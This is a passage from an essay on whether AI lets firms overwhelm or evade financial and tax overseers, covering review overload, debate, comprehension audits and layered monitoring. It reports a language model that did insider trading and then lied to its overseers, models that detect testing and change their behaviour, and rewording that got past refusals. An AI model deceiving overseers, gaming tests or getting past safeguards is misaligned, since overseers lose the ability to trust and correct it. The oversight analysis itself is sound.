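The best measurements of how much AI speeds up production come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. By April 2026, the average developer submitted 44 code changes a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself increased the number of changes by only about half.

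Spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per change, more than ten times the July 2025 figure. The company had set no limit on AI spending, so most other companies would probably gain less.

AI may reduce the cost of producing documents more than the cost of producing code, because code has to run, while a padded footnote only has to be accurate. But a firm that wants to obfuscate without lying still needs skilled people to check its documents for accuracy, as the tax experiment showed. Complicated structures also need real entities with bank accounts, directors and sometimes outside investors, and these still cost money even with AI.

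Large firms could already afford complexity, as Enron's modest professional fees showed, so lower fees would rarely change their decisions. Cheaper complexity matters more to people hiding smaller sums. In Guyton and colleagues' model, the fixed cost of concealment deters them. If that cost fell from $50,000 to $1,000 (invented figures), someone evading $5,000 in tax could afford it. A tax authority would then face well-hidden evasion by many more people, each owing too little to justify a long examination.

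AI could also find new schemes for escaping scrutiny. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay on his website (Schneier on Security), the security technologist Bruce Schneier treats the tax code as a kind of program that takes a year's financial information and calculates the tax owed. Like any program, it has bugs. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, on the same site, he asks how many an AI would find in the world's tax laws: "Dozens or millions?" The rules in Liu and colleagues' simulations were tiny compared with a national tax code, so the question is still open.

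Lawmakers may also add complexity. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders point out that lobbyists already help US legislators write intricate laws, and they expect legislators to use AI to keep up with the growing complexity. Filings would then get longer for reasons unrelated to concealment.

### Whether understanding keeps up

Developers at the software company normally ask a colleague to review each change before it goes live. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

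| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

These shares don't show how much extra work the reviewers did. There were 3.1 times as many changes, so they must have commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed must have risen about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment.

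The company reversed a slightly smaller share of its code changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss defects that take months to surface.

An overseer is in a worse position than the reviewers were. The developers were not trying to hide anything, and reviewers could ask them questions at any time. Faulty code also often fails, which exposes the fault, whereas a hidden guarantee may cause no trouble for years.

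AI may also produce more than people can properly review well before it produces anything too difficult for experts to understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make this argument about companies that develop AI. They found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

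Monitoring a whole financial system may be harder still. The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that the computing power needed grows with the system's complexity, and that supervisors can monitor only a small part of it. One reason is that supervisors have to watch connections as well as firms. A hundred firms can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect that a supervisor who tried to watch everything would receive a huge number of warnings, mostly false.

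They are more optimistic about routine supervision, such as consumer protection and fraud, where AI generally helps because data are plentiful, the rules change slowly and mistakes do little harm. Most attempts to escape scrutiny through complex filings probably fall into this area, although a structure like the bank conduits of 2007 belongs to both.

The software researcher Martin Monperrus concludes that people should not check AI's work, because review works only when the reviewer and the producer work at similar speeds. An AI can draft fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader needs for one. The software company has largely followed this advice and lets AI review most of its code. An overseer that did the same would still have to decide whether to trust the AI's reviews.

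### A weak judge and a strong arguer

Researchers have studied this problem through a method called debate. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the point on which they disagree. If two systems disagreed about whether a company had guaranteed a vehicle's debt, the one that said yes could quote the clause, and the judge would read one paragraph instead of 400 pages.

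In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between AI models, using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Software confirmed that the debaters' quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It again helped judges who lacked information that the debaters had, but the results were mixed when judges could already see everything relevant.

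Debate should therefore help an examiner more with finding a buried clause than with deciding whether a scheme is lawful. Both debaters in these experiments also had the same text, whereas a firm's AI would have the firm's internal records and the overseer's AI might not. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

Debate fails on some arguments because nobody can find the flaw, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments". Suppose a firm's AI defends a tax scheme with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The overseer's AI can detect that the conclusion is false but can't identify the wrong step, and the firm's AI may not be able to either. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge can't just trust the overseer's AI, because it could raise the same objection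 to a sound 100-step argument. This resembles the rigged CDOs, where buyers could suspect a cluster of bad loans but could not feasibly find it.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be right instead of having to find the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Legal disputes may not meet this condition, since the interpretation of a single word can decide a case.

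For tax schemes, the economic-substance doctrine is already a partial remedy, because it can spare an examiner the search for the faulty step.

### Whether overseers can match firms' AI

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) write in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that financial authorities are "already losing an arms race with the private sector". They also describe a "defender's dilemma", in which an attacker needs to find only one weakness while the authorities must watch the whole system. A bank looking for loopholes has the same advantage, since it needs only one that works.

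The arms-race claim is their judgement and not a result of their formal model, which concerns how AI could make financial crises faster and more severe. Overseers already use some AI, as the IRS's growing list of applications shows, and anyone can buy access to most leading models. The gap has more to do with money, staff and confidentiality. In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Danielsson and Uthemann explain that authorities hesitate to use commercial systems, particularly foreign ones, because these could leak the confidential information that supervisors hold about banks. Building a high-performing system of their own could cost authorities hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that an authority work with a vendor in its own country, where it would have more control.

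Even if a regulator's AI is as good as a firm's, the regulator may be unable to act on the AI's output. Danielsson and Uthemann ask who is accountable when a regulator's AI makes a decision, and how a firm could challenge that decision if the AI can't explain its reasons in terms a judge would understand. An examiner who wants to penalise a firm has to understand the case well enough to defend it, a test the firm doesn't face when it uses AI to draft a filing. This suggests that the hour of human work in the example may be hard to remove.

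People come to rely on AI after it does well on simple, repetitive work, and then give it harder decisions. An agency could therefore become most confident in its tools just as it starts using them on the complicated cases where they are least reliable.

AI may also become opaque in a different way as it improves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI. At one end is COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company disclosed it. At the other end are the most advanced models, some of which can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even with full disclosure, an overseer would not know how such a model behaves in ordinary use.

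Rost rated all six cases alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The arrangements for the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether the AI or the institutions cause the pattern. If the pattern is real, a firm that hands decisions to AI could no longer make itself understandable just by publishing the method.

### What overseers have to read

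Regulators' duty to process everything they receive varies a great deal. The IRS can leave most returns unexamined, but an American agency writing a rule has to consider every comment, and that duty makes information capture possible.

People flooded agencies with comments before modern chatbots existed. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal its internet rules were fake. One student sent 7.7 million of them using automated software. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and readers could not tell them from genuine ones. Weiss then withdrew them.

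These floods imitated public opinion, which is fairly manageable for an agency because it has to answer arguments rather than count votes, and software can group comments that make the same point. A thousand different technical objections, each with its own data, would take far more work to answer, but none of these floods involved that.

The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have faced something closer to it. They used to pay for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in AI-written reports that sounded plausible and took time to refute. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It could do so because no law required the scheme, whereas an agency can't decide to stop taking comments on its rules.

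Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Rewiring Democracy*, predict that courts will use AI to sort cases as the number of lawsuits grows. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, goes further and describes AI agents that negotiate contracts and go to court on their own behalf. The number of legal documents would then no longer depend on how many people had time to write them. Both works make predictions and do not measure an increase that has already happened.

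An overseer's workload also matters less than what happens to a filing that nobody reads. In the US, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and can normally complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information. An official who runs out of time in effect lets the merger through, so a complicated notification could help the companies even if officials have no duty to read every page.

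### The people a scheme no longer needs

Suppose a scheme needs 20 lawyers, accountants and managers, and each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is about 33%. If AI does most of the work and only three people know about it, the chance falls to about 6%. With a gain of $10 million and a penalty of $50 million, the larger group would face an expected penalty of about $17 million and the smaller one about $3 million. The scheme would become profitable without any change in what examiners can understand. (The figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another's decision to speak.)

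Professionals have been an uneven safeguard. Lawyers, accountants or tax advisers were involved at Enron, Lehman and KPMG, and few of them stopped anything. Their main contribution was probably the written record they left, from which investigators later learned what the firms had intended.

An AI system could leave a better record of intent. A manager who asks it for a version of a footnote that analysts won't follow has put the motive in writing, and investigators can demand the prompt as they would an email. But a firm can run a freely available model on its own computers and keep no record. The Systemic Risk Centre article warns that AI systems may leave limited evidence of how they reached a decision, and that investigators may be unable to tell whether the firm, the vendor, an executive or the developer was responsible.

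AI sometimes disobeys, but its disobedience doesn't necessarily protect the public. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, rewording the request avoided nearly all refusals. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model was told to make profits and obey securities law. It traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers, without needing any employee to agree to the concealment or know about it.

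Some gatekeepers will remain because the law requires them. Listed companies still need an outside auditor, and US chief executives must personally certify their company's accounts. AI is more likely to replace the junior staff who assemble a scheme than the people who approve it, but those junior staff know the details and have less to gain from keeping quiet.

### The case that AI helps overseers more

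Much of what overseers have missed was not hard to understand, such as the partnerships' mismatched balance sheets and the subsidiaries missing from public lists. AI that reads quickly and cheaply would first help overseers find problems like these, and that gain could outweigh whatever firms gain by making their documents more complicated. AI could also read every filing, so a firm could no longer hope that its own would go unread.

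The advantage is less certain if the firm has already tested its drafts on the same commercial models. An overseer could respond by asking each firm different questions, chosen after it has filed.

Rule-makers can use AI to look for loopholes before anyone exploits them. Schneier wrote in the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* (2021) that legislators could test new tax laws this way. He worried more about existing laws, because governments have no way of dealing with an AI that finds hundreds of loopholes at once. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports his view that software companies can fix flaws quickly, but human institutions change much more slowly. The IRS's eight-year effort to restrict land deductions supports this view.

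Overseers can also change who is harmed by a flood of filings. Suppose the 20,000 filings come from 1,000 firms, one of which sent 19,001. If the overseer divides its hours by filing, that firm takes up 95% of its time. If it gives each firm ten hours, the other 999 get the same attention as before, and the flooding firm gets ten hours for everything it sent. If the overseer then treated whatever it couldn't read in that time as not filed, the flood would hurt only the firm that sent it. The firm could respond by filing through hundreds of separate companies, so the overseer would need to know who owns them, and BCCI and many-tiered partnerships made ownership difficult to trace.

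An overseer can most easily refuse what it can't understand when the firm needs its permission. According to Rost, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, but none that used generative AI. Its reviewers can still assess how most of the authorised devices perform. The lack of generative devices may be partly because few companies had applied, but a maker that can't produce convincing evidence has to wait. This approach hurts honest firms with complicated products, and patients who would have benefited from those products.

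Producers can also prove their claims, as with the certificates that make some hard computations easy to check. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar check on human understanding, called a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The group must thoroughly understand the design and how it behaves, but nobody has to explain what goes on inside a neural network. If the group fails, work on that piece stops until the group can pass, and repeated failures can lead to suspension of the unit's right to release anything.

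Bodkin and colleagues designed this for AI research, and they know of no published scheme for the most advanced AI that requires such understanding for work to continue. Their approach could be adapted to other firms. An auditor could pick one of a bank's special purpose vehicles at random and ask the finance director what it is for, who bears the losses and why a plain loan wouldn't do. The auditor wouldn't need to examine every vehicle, because the chance of selection would give the bank a reason to understand them all. A director who couldn't answer would find it hard to claim that the vehicle met a business need. But a firm could rehearse its answers, and one that fully understands a scheme can still lie about its purpose.

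Other proposals would automate the monitoring. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to connect their AI directly to banks' AI to test how a bank's system would respond to a given event. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of monitoring: controls beside each AI model, further controls across the firm, a regulator's own AI agents watching the whole industry, and independent auditors. The firm would run the first two layers, so the regulator and the auditors would have to catch any tampering with them.

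Kolt expects legal institutions to be "both bolstered and undermined" by AI's superhuman capacity to handle information and enforce rules. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether overseers can observe results themselves or must rely on what a firm's system reports. Volkswagen, caught cheating on emissions tests in 2015, had programmed its cars to recognise the test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without having to understand the software. A bank supervisor could do much the same by comparing the answers a bank's AI gives in tests with the trades the bank later makes.
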